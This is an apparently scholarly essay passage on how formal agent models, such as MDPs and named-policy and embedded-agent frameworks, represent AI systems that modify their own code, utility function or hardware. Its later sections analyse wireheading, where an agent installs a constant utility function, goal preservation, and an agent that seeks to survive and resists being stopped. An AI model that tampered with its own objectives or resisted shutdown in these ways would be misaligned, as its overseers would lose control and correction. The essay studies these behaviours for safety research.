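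The builders could waterproof the computer, drain the pond or specify a different policy. But they can see the need for any of these only if they know what water does to processors and where the specified policy will take the robot. So even if the fixed policy is read as a specification, the builders still need a theory of the robot as a physical thing to find out whether that specification is achievable.

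The best answer to the objection is that Holtman never offered the theorem as a complete safety case. The paper's section on protecting the core considers several ways an agent might still damage its own safety mechanisms. Holtman writes that designers have many techniques for reducing these risks, but none that provably eliminates them. Holtman concludes that a powerful agent needs several independent safeguards, and that public debate should be about what level of risk is acceptable. A proof that a sorting program is correct has the same limitation as the theorem, because it assumes that the processor runs the program as written. Programmers still find such proofs useful for telling mistakes in the program from faults in the machine. Investigators of an accident can likewise use an agent's specification to check whether the core did what was required. If it did, the designers specified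 the wrong policy; otherwise, they failed to build or protect the core properly.

The objection is correct that the specification reading carries the risk that the core won't comply. This would defeat the reading only if nobody could make a core comply for long enough to be useful, which depends on the machine and its surroundings.

### Requirements that no machine can meet

A specification may also require a calculation that no computer can carry out exactly. AIXI, the extreme case, chooses each action by considering every program that might be producing its percepts, with more weight on the shorter ones. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers. If AIXI were a specification, every machine anyone could build would fail to meet it.

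The factual planning agent has a milder form of the problem. Its specification calls for the optimal policy in a new planning world at every step, which is usually too hard to compute exactly. Holtman therefore defines an approximately optimal policy,

π⁺ = 𝒜(b).

Here b is the planning diagram with a trial policy written above its action nodes, and 𝒜 is a procedure that uses the diagram to construct a policy that does "a reasonable job" of maximising the expected reward.

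One simple choice of 𝒜 looks a fixed number of steps ahead, picks the plan with the highest total, takes its first action and then plans again. For the orchard robot in the near row, with a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are as follows:

| Steps ahead | Best plan that starts with "pick" | Best plan that starts with "walk" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | pick |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | pick |
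| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | walk |

A robot that looks two steps ahead makes the same comparison at every step and gets the same answer, so it stays in the near row forever, for a discounted total of 10. A robot that looks three steps ahead walks to the far row and gets 18, the same as the optimal policy. Either rule would serve as a specification, and any small computer could follow it.

Designers may even want an agent to have a short planning horizon. Holtman defines an agent that looks only N steps ahead but goes on acting indefinitely. It never starts a project whose rewards all come more than N steps later, so its overseers have fewer long-term schemes to watch for. The agent's planning world ends after N steps and the real world does not, which makes the planning world an inaccurate theory of the future. Holtman specifies it deliberately because of how it makes the agent behave.

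A reader of Holtman's posts remarked that people plan in pieces such as "go to the store", which take an unpredictable number of small movements, and asked how a limited horizon could work for an agent that plans this way. Holtman answered that one can treat these pieces as an approximation to step-by-step planning. For each piece, the agent learns to predict where it will end up, how long the piece will take and how much reward it will collect on the way. The value of a piece is then roughly that reward plus the discounted value of the place where it ends. For the orchard robot, "walk to the far row and pick there nine times" takes ten steps and collects 11.03 in discounted reward. The robot ends in the far row, which is worth 20, or 6.97 after discounting by 0.9¹⁰. The total is 18, which matches the step-by-step calculation. If the robot thought the piece took only five steps, it would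 discount the 20 too little and get 22.8. Holtman notes that without a usable estimate of how long each piece takes, designers could not build even an approximate version of the limited-horizon agent.

Approximation answers the objection about computability, but "a reasonable job" is too vague for an inspector to check. To make the requirement testable, the designers have to name a procedure 𝒜 and say how long it may run. The correct output is then whatever 𝒜 gives. They must also recheck every theorem they proved for the optimal policy. For example, the optimal robot ends up in the far row, but the one that looks two steps ahead does not. Other properties don't depend on how well the agent plans. If the specification requires the core to output nothing once somebody has pressed a stop button, a compliant core will do so whichever planner it uses. Theorems of this sort carry over to real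 machines more easily than theorems about what an optimal agent would choose.

### Does the assumption limit what designers think of?

Flint makes a different complaint in *Pitfalls of the agent model* (April 2021), published nearly three months after Holtman's series began. Flint thinks the agent model is very powerful and says that leaving things out is not in itself a reason to discard a model. But Flint warns that people who use one model for everything stop noticing that it is a model, and so overlook machines that it does not describe well.

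Of the twelve pitfalls Flint lists, the most important for design is the "agency hand-off fallacy". A designer correctly expects that an AI system will influence the future, but also assumes that it must contain an unchanging decision algorithm, and so builds one that does. This creates a moment when people hand over their influence to the machine. The designer then seems to have only two options, which are to solve a long list of philosophical and technical problems before that moment or to release a powerful system that may act in ways people would not approve of. Flint considers this a false choice that comes from the designer's assumption, not from the nature of machines. Rohin Shah used this pitfall as his example when he summarized the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, and Flint approved the summary.

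People can keep influencing a machine with a fixed policy after they switch it on, because a history-based policy can respond to what they tell the machine later. Holtman's paper, for example, includes an agent with an input terminal through which people can go on improving its reward function while it runs. The agent's policy stays fixed throughout, and that policy includes taking up new instructions. Treating the fixed policy as a requirement on the machine therefore does not commit a designer to a fixed goal.

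Flint's point partly holds. The designers have fewer problems to solve before release than in Flint's scenario, but they still have to decide whose later instructions count, and what happens when instructions conflict or when the agent could influence the person at the terminal. A mistake in these decisions may be hard to correct through the terminal itself.

Flint's claim about designers' imaginations is psychological, and the essay supports it with invented scenarios rather than cases from actual projects. By 2026, agents that edit their own code or weights had become a busy area of research, so the standard model has not stopped people from thinking of them, contrary to the strongest form of the claim. The model may still influence which designs people treat as normal. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* presents the split between a language model and its runtime as one option among several.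 It compares how bounded services, Cartesian agents and integrated agents, its three approaches to control, trade off autonomy, robustness and human oversight. On that account, the split makes agents easier to assemble from parts and easier to govern. Designers may have chosen it for those reasons, rather than because they failed to imagine anything else.

### How much of the theory depends on a fixed policy?

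Flint considers fixing the model by letting some actions change the policy. According to Flint, if actions can modify any aspect of the policy, "all the way to the bottom", then the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer hold, older planning and control algorithms stop working, and the conclusions economists draw from the rational actor model no longer hold either.

The orchard model is small enough to check this. Let c be the program in the robot's core and, to keep things simple, suppose that c looks only at the current state s. Now make the program part of the world's state, so that actions can change it. The world then moves from (s, c) to some new pair (s′, c′), and the value of a starting point is

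V(s, c) = Σ P(s′, c′ | s, c, a) × [R(s, s′) + γ V(s′, c′)], where a = c(s).

This is still a Bellman equation, so the theory of evaluating policies applies. Given the probabilities, one can calculate the value of any program in any state, accounting for the chance that the program will damage or replace itself.

The theory of choosing actions no longer applies in its old form. The standard equation for the optimal policy takes the maximum over all the actions available in a state. In the enlarged state (s, c), c has already determined the action, so there is nothing left to maximise over. One can still ask which starting program is best, but whoever installs that program makes the choice. Flint is right that a basic part of the theory fails, although "stop working" is too sweeping.

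Researchers who make the policy modifiable have generally kept some other component fixed. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an action picks the next policy by name, and the standard agent is the special case in which only one name is available. No action can alter the interpreter that turns a name into a policy. They also assume that the environment's percepts don't depend on how the agent has modified itself. Their theorems therefore don't contradict Flint, who was writing about a model with no such fixed component.

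A minimum requirement on the machine need not be very restrictive. Wang, Dorchen and Jin treat changes to an agent's learning algorithm as a policy-selection problem that the standard theory of online and continual learning can already handle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) changes more of the theory. It defines agents whose beliefs cover both their own policy and the environment, and constructs a universally intelligent agent of this kind. So the theorems Flint had in mind do depend on their assumptions, but several have successors that use different assumptions.

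### Which of Flint's points survive?

Several of the twelve pitfalls depend on confusing a fixed policy with fixed behaviour. Flint describes a person who has caused harm, blames an unchangeable algorithm inside themselves, and fights it when they could simply act differently. He also describes a machine that attacks another instead of negotiating, because it assumes that part of the other machine's behaviour cannot change. But a fixed history-based policy can give a different action after a bad result or a rival's offer, because both are part of the history. These pitfalls are misunderstandings of the model, and somebody who separates learning from self-modification has no reason to fall into them, though other people may well do so and Flint's warnings may help them.

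The same is true of Flint's remark that classical reinforcement learning doesn't consider neural networks whose coefficients change from one time step to the next. This is a fair description of a search that tries one set of coefficients at a time and runs each unchanged, but it doesn't fit agents that learn while they act, because they follow a single history-based policy even as their coefficients change.

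Flint's point about human values is stronger. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's reward function from their behavior. If the reward function could change arbitrarily at every step, each action could have its own explanation, and the observations couldn't show which one was right. The method therefore assumes that the function is fixed, although Flint suggests that it might also work with a limit on how fast the function can change. A machine that makes this assumption about a growing child will misjudge what the child is going to want. One history-based policy may describe the child's development from age five to fifteen as "learning", but that doesn't solve the problem, because the machine infers a simple, stable set of goals, which the child may not have.

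The assumption can be rescued formally, but the result is of little use. Everitt and colleagues observe that in the standard model every policy is optimal for some utility function, namely the one that assigns the maximum value whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. Holtman uses the same construction to show that any behaviour can count as economically rational. With this function, the child has had fixed values all along. But writing the function down requires knowing everything the child will ever do, so a machine cannot use it to predict anything.

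Flint's points about hardware still hold almost entirely under Holtman's reading. The first is that engineers who concentrate on the decision algorithm may neglect the sensors, motors and computers that carry it out. Holtman's reading may help by making the requirement on the computer explicit, but the specification contains no advice on how to meet it. The second is that when a machine with an explicit model of itself as an agent makes a physical error, its self-model can't represent the fault, so the machine is likely to look for the cause in the environment.

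Holtman's planning agents avoid this last mistake because they have no self-model. A second learning system could learn an approximation of the agent's own policy from the observational record, which shows what the core did at each step, but none of the planning worlds in Holtman's paper uses such an approximation. The planning model can still end up containing some knowledge of the core's hardware when the agent has to infer its surroundings from partial observations, but the design does not rely on that knowledge.

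Treating the fixed policy as a requirement does not remove the pitfall that matters most for self-modification. Flint observes that a machine with the standard model inside it will not expect its actions to affect its own decision algorithm, so it may overlook some of their consequences. Whatever the designers intend by their own model of the agent, the planning model inside the agent is a theory, because the agent uses it to predict what will happen. Suppose the orchard robot's trip to the far row scrambles its program with probability q, so that it never picks another apple. The trip is then worth 18 × (1 − q), while staying in the near row is worth 10, so the robot should stay whenever q is above 4/9. But the factual planning agent assumes that it will still choose the best action after it arrives, so it values the trip at 18 whatever q is. Even if the trip is certain to scramble its program,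 its specified output in the near row is "walk", so the robot complies with its specification until it reaches the far row.

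## Can the formalism be rewritten so that actions change the policy?

The planning agent in the orchard overvalues a trip that may scramble its program, because its planning model has no variable for that program. Researchers have added such a variable in two main ways. One includes the condition of the compute core in the world state. The other has each action specify the policy that will choose the next action.

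### Adding the core to the state

To represent a crushed processor in an MDP, the modeller has to add a "processor crushed" state and write transition probabilities that do not depend on the action once the core has changed. Otherwise the modelled robot's choices in that state could still affect what happens next.

Let the state be a pair (s, c), where s describes the world outside the core and c is the core's condition. Write P(s′, c′ | s, c, m) for the probability that the world and the core move to (s′, c′) when the core sends the motors command m. The enlarged model's transition function T is then

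T(s′, c′ | s, c, a) = P(s′, c′ | s, c, a) while the core is intact, and

T(s′, c′ | s, c, a) = P(s′, c′ | s, c, c(s)) afterwards,

where c(s) is the command that a core in condition c really sends. The chosen action a does not appear on the right-hand side of the second line. For a dead core, c(s) is "no command".

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for its ordinary work. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 10. At the first step only, it may take a shortcut that pays 3, but the shortcut destroys its core with probability 0.5, and a robot with no core earns nothing. In a model without a variable for the core, the robot simply goes back to work afterwards, so the shortcut is worth

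3 + 0.9 × 10 = 3 + 9 = 12.

This beats 10, so the robot should take it. In the enlarged model, the robot has an even chance of arriving in a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, so the shortcut is worth

3 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 3 + 4.5 = 7.5,

and the robot should keep working. The rewards for work and for the shortcut are the same in both calculations, as are the discount factor and the available actions. The extra variable alone reverses the choice.

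If the altered core still works at half speed and earns 0.5 per step, the shortcut is worth 9.75, which is still slightly too little to justify taking it. If the shortcut instead has an even chance of improving the core, so that the robot earns 1.5 per step from then on, the shortcut is worth 14.25.

The enlarged model is still an MDP, so the standard theorems apply to it. The modeller can also still look for the best action in every state where the core is intact, whereas the model whose state contains the robot's whole program leaves no choice to optimise.

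This construction also covers the bandit robot that may crack its battery while opening its own case. In the enlarged model, the policy chooses "right" whether or not the battery has cracked, but if it has cracked, the transition function makes the arm pull left.

### What "action" means after the damage

The drawback is that, after the damage, the "action" in the model is only what the intact policy would have output, while the machine sends some other command, or none. *Discovering Agents* (2022) shows the same separation in a causal diagram of decisions that a human can override. Each decision has an arrow only to a second variable, the action as carried out, which then affects the world.

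Nobody can observe what a destroyed core would have chosen. This does not affect the calculation of values, because every action in the destroyed state is worth 0, but it does matter for safety theorems. For example, a designer might prove that the policy chooses "stop" in every state after somebody has pressed the stop button. In the enlarged model, this remains true even in states where an altered core is driving the arm into a wall, because the theorem covers only the policy's choices, not the commands that reach the motors.

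Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish the agent's virtual policy, π, from its empirical policy, which describes the actions it carries out. Their model adds to the MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its virtual policy is π. In an ordinary MDP the two policies are identical. Because P_A takes the whole policy as input, it can also represent a supervisor who examines a neural network and lets it act only if satisfied.

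Their results show that it matters whether the modeller writes the damage into P_A or into the transitions and rewards. The Bellman equation for the optimal policy assumes that the agent will carry out the best action at the next step. Langlois and Everitt prove that its solution doesn't depend on P_A, so it is the optimal policy for a world in which nothing modifies the agent's actions. Suppose the modeller leaves the reward for "work" at 1 in the damaged state, but has P_A replace every action there with "stand still". The Bellman equation then gives the damaged state a value of 10 and the shortcut a value of 12. If the modeller instead writes the damage into the transitions and rewards, as above, it gives 0 and 7.5.

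Q-learning relies on this equation, and Langlois and Everitt prove that its extension to their model converges to the same solution. A search that tries whole policies and compares their total rewards would value the shortcut correctly in either version. So even if a formalism can represent damage, a learning algorithm may not take that damage into account.

A similar problem affects the history that a policy reads. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) point out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, which can alter it. A modeller can put the memory's contents into the state and let the policy read those instead of the true history. Orseau and Ring show that in certain environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. To see how this could happen, suppose a robot must press each of two buttons once, in either order, and something wipes its memory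 after the first press. A deterministic program presses the same button twice and always fails, while a program that tosses a coin before each press succeeds half the time.

### Actions that name the next policy

Putting the core into the state suits accidents. For a coding agent that deliberately edits its own code, it is more natural to make the choice of the next program part of the action, as Everitt and colleagues do. Their model has four components:

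- W is a finite set of world actions, such as "work" and "stand still".
- ℰ is a finite set of percepts.
- N is a set of names for policies.
- ι is a function that gives the policy belonging to each name.

An action is a pair, aₜ = (wₜ, nₜ₊₁), where wₜ acts on the world and nₜ₊₁ names the policy that will choose the next pair. The function ι maps each name to a policy, so that next policy is ι(nₜ₊₁). The agent can keep its current policy by choosing a name for it. The obvious choice is to let the names be computer programs and ι an interpreter that runs them. Each policy takes the whole history as input, including the names chosen so far.

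Everitt and colleagues show by counting that an action can't contain the next policy itself in place of a name for it. Suppose there are two world actions, one percept and exactly three policies. After one step there are 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 possible histories, because a history records the world action, the chosen policy and the percept. After each history, a policy can choose any of 2 × 3 = 6 actions. This gives 6⁶ = 46,656 ways to behave at the second step alone. Each requires a different policy, which contradicts the assumption that there are only three. Assuming more policies doesn't help, because each one adds more histories and actions.

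The argument also covers infinite sets, with the help of Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members. Let Π be the set of all policies and |Π| its size. If any policy could appear in a history, there would be at least |Π| histories, and so at least 2^|Π| functions from histories to actions. All these functions are policies, which gives

|Π| ≥ 2^|Π| > |Π|,

a contradiction.

Having actions select policies by name removes the contradiction, but some policies must then lack a name. To construct one, take, for each name n, a one-step history in which the agent chose n. Let δ be a policy that, after each of these histories, takes a different world action from the one the corresponding ι(n) takes. Then δ differs from every named policy after at least one history, so it has no name and no action can select it.

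For a physical machine this is hardly a restriction, because the machine can run only programs that fit in its memory. The best policy might not have a name, but Everitt and colleagues prove that the modeller can always add a name for an optimal policy. Adding a name enlarges the set of actions, which changes the problem, so they use a policy that always picks its own new name again and show that it is still optimal in the enlarged problem.

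### Realistic and ignorant predictions

Once the policy can change, there are two ways to predict what an agent that starts with policy π₁ will do. Everitt and colleagues define a probability measure, an assignment of probabilities to possible histories, for each. The *realistic* measure takes each action from the policy that is running at the time:

ρ_re(aₜ | h) = πₜ(aₜ | h).

The *ignorant* measure takes every action from the initial policy, whatever the agent has done to itself since:

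ρ_ig(aₜ | h) = π₁(aₜ | h).

The realistic and ignorant measures give the percepts the same probabilities, but they can assign different values to the same initial policy. Suppose this policy takes the shortcut at the first step, names "idler" as the next policy, and prescribes "work" after every longer history. Under the idler policy, the robot stands still and keeps naming "idler" as the next policy. The realistic measure gives the initial policy a value of 3, because the robot earns 3 and then nothing. The ignorant measure gives it a value of 12, because the robot earns 3 and then works.

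If N contains only one name, n₁, every action has the form (w, n₁). The running policy is then π₁ at every step, and the two measures agree. The second half of each action carries no information, and leaving it out gives back the standard agent.

In this model a modification always succeeds, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge overestimates an agent's ability to modify itself. The model also can't directly represent a shortcut that destroys the core half the time, because each action names a definite policy. The agent could name a policy of standing still if a percept reports damage, but this doesn't help if no sensor registers the damage.

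Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, allow for such accidents. In their model, the next policy is random, with probabilities µ(πₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, πₜ) that depend on the current state, action and policy. Unlike the standard diagram, theirs has a node for the policy at each step, with arrows into it from the previous state, action and policy.

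Everitt and Hutter also distinguish two kinds of prediction. A "self-corruption aware" prediction sets the policy for the current step and allows for later changes to it. An "unaware" one keeps the same policy at every later step. For the original shortcut, with its even chance of destruction, the aware prediction gives 7.5 and the unaware one gives 12. The MDP gives the same values with and without the core in its state, respectively.

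### Does naming policies add any new behaviour?

Everitt and colleagues prove that for every policy in their named-policy model, there is an ordinary history-based policy that chooses only world actions and produces the same sequences of world actions and percepts with the same probabilities. The ordinary policy's value in the standard model equals the original policy's realistic value. After any world history, the ordinary policy does what the named policy running by then would do. For the robot that names "idler", the equivalent policy is "take the shortcut, then stand still forever".

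A fixed policy could therefore also explain anything this model explains about the robot's movements. But the model can also describe an agent that is wrong about its own future, such as one that expects to earn 12 and earns 3.

The proof assumes that percepts do not depend on which policies the agent has named. That assumption fails if somebody can read the agent's code. Suppose a farmer inspects each robot's program and pays only for robots that contain a stop routine. Two robots that have picked the same apples in the same order may then receive different payments.

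Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, had already considered an agent that can modify its own code and whose environment can read its description but not change it. Their paper introduced the "Simpleton Gambit", which the LessWrong Wiki describes as an offer of extremely high reward in return for losing the ability to take any further action except a default one.

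*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Ring and Orseau, also lets the environment write the agent's code. Each action consists of a component that alters the agent's own inputs, a world action, and a proposed next program. The environment returns an observation and the program that will run next, which may differ from the proposed one. In one of the paper's environments, a certain action makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and restore it at the next.

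The standard value formula adds the value of the best next action. The revised formula instead adds the value of c(h′), the action that the returned program c would choose after the new history h′. If c is damaged, the formula uses the damaged program's choice. The code is inside the environment, but an infinitely fast device outside it runs the code, so the model can represent damage to the program but not to the processor.

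Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, uses policy functions that return both an action and the next policy function:

π(h) = ⟨a′, π′⟩.

Hibbard's histories record actions and observations but not earlier choices of policy, so the counting argument does not rule out his definition. He leaves open how to define the set of policy functions, and suggests a set of programs as one possibility. His theorem about these agents assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. The framework does not include the agent's physical implementation, though Hibbard thinks it would be useful to include the implementation in the agent's model of its environment.

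### Agents whose sensors and limbs can change too

*Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) sets out a model in which the world can change an agent, as when a household robot gains a camera, loses an arm or has its software rewritten by a virus. An agent consists of a set of sensors, a set of available actions and a "brain". At each step, the brain takes in the reward, the sensor readings and the list of available actions, and returns an action and an updated brain. The world's transition function then takes the state, all the agents and their actions, and returns a new state and a new list of agents, so it can alter, delete or add agents. The agent-environment process in *Qualia Optimization* (2025) also adds the agent and its state to an MDP, to cover a wide range of AI systems.

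Miles built toy problems in which standard learning methods fail. In the simplest, an agent walks around a 10 × 10 grid, earning a reward of 1 each time it reaches a goal and then returning to the start. One cell contains whisky, and stepping on it permanently raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it chooses nine moves out of ten at random. Over 20,000 steps, the Q-learning agent failed to avoid the whisky.

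Miles then added a "java" cell that lowers the exploration rate to 0.05, and reports that the Q-learning agent learned to drink the java and avoid the whisky. A simpler explanation may be that an agent moving mostly at random will soon reach the java by chance, and Q-learning's update rule contains no term for the exploration rate. When Miles added "soap", which wipes the agent's table of learned values, Q-learning again failed to earn much reward.

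In a second problem, which resembles ordinary computer work, the agent sorts files. It earns one point for each line it corrects and loses a tenth of a point for each swap. Three of the files are programs. One gives the agent a more efficient sorting method, one removes its ability to sort, and one erases its table of learned values. A Q-learning agent that could not run programs did reasonably well with its original sorting method, but one that could run them lost its ability to sort and earned nothing.

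A modeller could add "drunk" to the state of the grid and let the transitions randomise nine moves in ten. That would be an ordinary MDP, so these results don't show that an MDP cannot express the problems. But even with the right set of states, a single agent learning by trial and error has to drink the whisky to find out what it does. In the first version nothing reverses the effect, so the agent gets this evidence too late to use it.

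In Miles's own algorithm, "just-copy-it", an agent that finds a possible modification creates a restricted copy of itself, lets the copy take the modification, and watches how much reward it earns. In the thesis's detailed pseudocode, the trial lasts 1,000 steps. The agent then deletes the copy, and takes the modification itself only if the copy did better. This agent learned to avoid the soap, and in the file problem it ran the useful program and avoided the harmful ones. In one run, however, its copy happened to earn more after drinking the whisky, so the agent drank it too. The agent also consistently refused a camera that would have let it see further, because the copy needed longer than the trial to learn from the extra information.

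The grid comparison is uneven because Miles's agent could sense which cells would modify it and could copy itself, while the Q-learning agent could do neither. Miles argues that plain Q-learning would gain nothing from these abilities, because it would create and delete copies at random and still walk onto the whisky. That is plausible, but the experiments mainly show that copying works when an agent can recognise a modification in advance.

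The model is general enough to let a sensor read other agents, including their sensors, which can make definitions circular. Miles describes two agents whose sensors each return whatever the other's returns, so neither sensor has a defined reading. Miles suggests ruling out such cases by limiting the computing resources of brains and sensors.

### What "cannot represent" can still mean

These constructions show that an MDP can describe a machine whose actions damage or rewrite its core, so "standard models cannot represent self-modification" is false as a claim about all MDPs. It is true of any MDP that has no variable for the core. Such a model assigns the shortcut a value of 12 instead of 7.5, and its user will choose wrongly.

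To add the variable, a modeller has to know what can happen to the core. A one-kilobyte memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible contents. The modeller has to group these into a few conditions, such as "intact", "half speed" and "dead", and may leave out the one that matters.

A robot that has to learn its own planning model cannot learn from its own experience that the shortcut destroys cores, because a robot with a destroyed core records no further observations. It must either watch another robot, as Miles's agent watches its copy, work out the danger from what it knows about processors, or rely on its designers. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent already knows what each modification will do, and call relaxing this assumption an important next step. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, warn that if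 an agent's reasoning about its successors is too powerful, the reasoning becomes inconsistent and the agent may make obviously bad changes, but if it is too weak, the agent cannot make even obviously good ones.

The claim can also mean that every such model contains something the agent cannot change. That is true of all the models above, although what the agent cannot change differs from model to model.

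| Model | What can change during a run | What no action can change |
|---|---|---|
| Core added to the state | the core's condition | the policy for an intact core; the rule for how altered cores behave |
| Everitt and colleagues | which named policy runs | the interpreter ι |
| Everitt and Hutter | the policy, by choice or accident | the probabilities of each change |
| Ring and Orseau | the agent's code | the device that runs the code |
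| Hibbard | the policy function | the physical implementation |
| Miles | brain, sensors and available actions | the transition function; the reward channel |

A modeller can always move one more item from the right-hand column to the middle one. For example, actions could choose the interpreter as well as the program. But the model would then need a rule for how each interpreter runs programs, and no action could change that rule. The process can end with the laws of physics as the only fixed rule. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) presents a model of this kind, in which the environment itself computes the agent. Such models come closest to the agents that Demski and Garrabrant describe, which must reason about themselves as physical systems made of modifiable parts.

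A model can safely treat as fixed anything the agent cannot alter, such as the robot vacuum cleaner's program or the laws of physics. It is a mistake to treat the processor as fixed if the robot's arm can reach it.

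## Would an agent that can change its policy choose to?

An agent that can rewrite its own software can usually also rewrite the utility function it uses to score outcomes. Schmidhuber and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro both expect such an agent to leave that function alone, because it can judge a new function only by its current one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give the example of a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and considers switching to thumbtacks. The machine would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, so it would probably keep the old one.

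Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may replace its utility function only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicts that almost all AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification, a tendency that researchers call goal preservation. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on that paper, Omohundro (2009) imagines an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, perhaps from an arsonist. The changed agent would work against what the original wanted, so the original has good reason to prevent the change.

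The lecture also lists three exceptions, which all arise because a utility function is stored somewhere in the physical world. If an agent's utility function refers to the function's own stored contents, the agent could score well by editing them. A very large function might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. Finally, if other agents can read the function, an agent may deter an attack by changing the function to value revenge, even revenge that would harm the agent itself. Omohundro considers the first two cases unlikely and the third more interesting.

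Hibbard turned the argument into a theorem about agents whose policies return both an action and the next policy. If π returns the action a′ and the next policy π′ after history h, its value is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′),

averaged over the observations that might follow a′. Each policy therefore gets credit for what its successor will achieve, and not for what it would have achieved itself. Let π* be the policy that always picks the action and successor with the highest value. Hibbard proves that π* always picks itself as its successor.

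The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, π* switches to a different policy because that policy is strictly better. Then after at least one possible next observation, the other policy does strictly better than π*. But π* also picks the best available action and successor after that observation, so no policy can do strictly better.

This proof assumes that π* switches only for a strict improvement. Hibbard finds that reasonable, since an agent has no reason to make the effort of changing for no gain. But an agent need not break ties this way. Schmidhuber describes a variant of the Gödel machine that rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse. For agents that may break ties either way, Hibbard's proposition shows only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself.

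### Three ways to value a change

Everitt and colleagues study the question in their named-policy model and in a version where an action installs a new utility function instead of a new policy. In that version, the agent follows an optimal policy for its current utility function. Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by submitting moves as text. It receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its initial utility function, u₁, is the latest reward. The designers want the agent to play chess well, but a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces u₁ with a function that returns 1 for every history.

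Whether the agent uses this command depends on how it calculates the value of an action a after a history h. Let u be the utility function it has while it makes the calculation, and u′ the function that a installs. Let π be the policy it is evaluating, and π′ the policy that will actually run after a. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of value:

- Hedonistic: Q(ha) = E[u′(hae) + γ V^π(hae)]
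- Ignorant: Q(ha) = E[u(hae) + γ V^π(hae)]
- Realistic: Q(ha) = E[u(hae) + γ V^π′(hae)]

As in the standard model, E is the average over the next percept e, and V is the value of following a policy from then on. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents score the whole future by their present utility function. The ignorant agent predicts its actions with the ignorant measure, as if its present policy would continue, and the realistic agent uses the realistic measure.

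Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step by playing well. With the constant function installed, every move is equally good by its own lights, so suppose it then plays legal moves at random and earns 0.1. In the formal model, it can make a chess move and install a new function in the same step. The three calculations come out as follows:

| Type of value | Keep u₁ | Install the constant function | Choice |
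|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | install |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 | keep |

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the u₁ it can expect to collect under the policies that actually run. By that measure, installing the constant function has a value of 1.5 for all three agents, so only the realistic agent has calculated that value correctly.

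### The hedonistic agent

Theorem 14 in their paper covers the first row. It states that, after any history, a policy that installs the constant function at every step has the highest possible hedonistic value, whatever else it does. This is because such a policy scores 1, the maximum, at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

The hedonistic formula also ignores the effect of a change on later behaviour, because it contains π where the realistic formula has π′. Correcting this would not help, because Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds for a hedonistic agent that predicts its future policies accurately. Such an agent would foresee that it will play terrible chess, but also that its future utility function will not penalise this.

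Once the constant function is in place, every outcome has the same score at each step, so the agent's later behaviour is hard to predict. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent cares only about surviving to keep collecting its score, and could be hard to stop. A less dangerous agent might not care whether anyone switches it off.

The hedonistic agent looks like a counterexample to goal preservation, but it can also be described as having always had one fixed goal, a high score from whatever function it holds. Miller and colleagues make a similar argument about wireheading, in which an agent manipulates its internal measure of success instead of doing what the measure was meant to track. They argue that such an agent wanted a high reading all along and that its designers were mistaken about its goal. Omohundro's lecture gives a related example of a chess robot that counts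 its wins in a register. If its utility function is the number in the register, the robot can simply increase the number, but if the function refers to games actually won, this gains it nothing. An agent that preserves its goal keeps the one its designers put into it, which may not be the one they intended.

### The ignorant agent

Theorem 15 shows that two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in which successor they install after one particular history. An ignorant agent predicts that its present policy will choose all its later actions, so it predicts the same moves in both cases. Its beliefs and utility function do not depend on modifications, so it also predicts the same percepts and scores. For simplicity, the theorem covers only policies that ignore the record of past modifications.

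An ignorant agent therefore has no preference between keeping its policy and installing one that plays terribly. It calculates that both choices are optimal, so it has no reason to avoid damaging its own circuits.

The ignorant agent is indifferent only if the change doesn't affect its immediate reward. Suppose the command takes the place of a chess move and earns nothing at that step. The agent then values the command at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is less than 6, so it keeps u₁. This is the right choice, but the agent makes it only because of the lost move. If a harmful change comes with a reward, as with the shortcut that may destroy a robot's core, the ignorant agent chooses it.

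*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small environments for studying safety problems, includes a test with this structure called *whisky and gold*. On its way to some gold, an agent can drink whisky, which makes most of its later moves random, as in Miles's grid. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which uses these environments with agents built on language models, describes the whisky as giving a small reward. In the original experiments, Q-learning behaved like an ignorant agent, because the best policy after drinking, if the agent could follow it, is still to walk straight to the gold. Sarsa learned that drinking leads to poor results.

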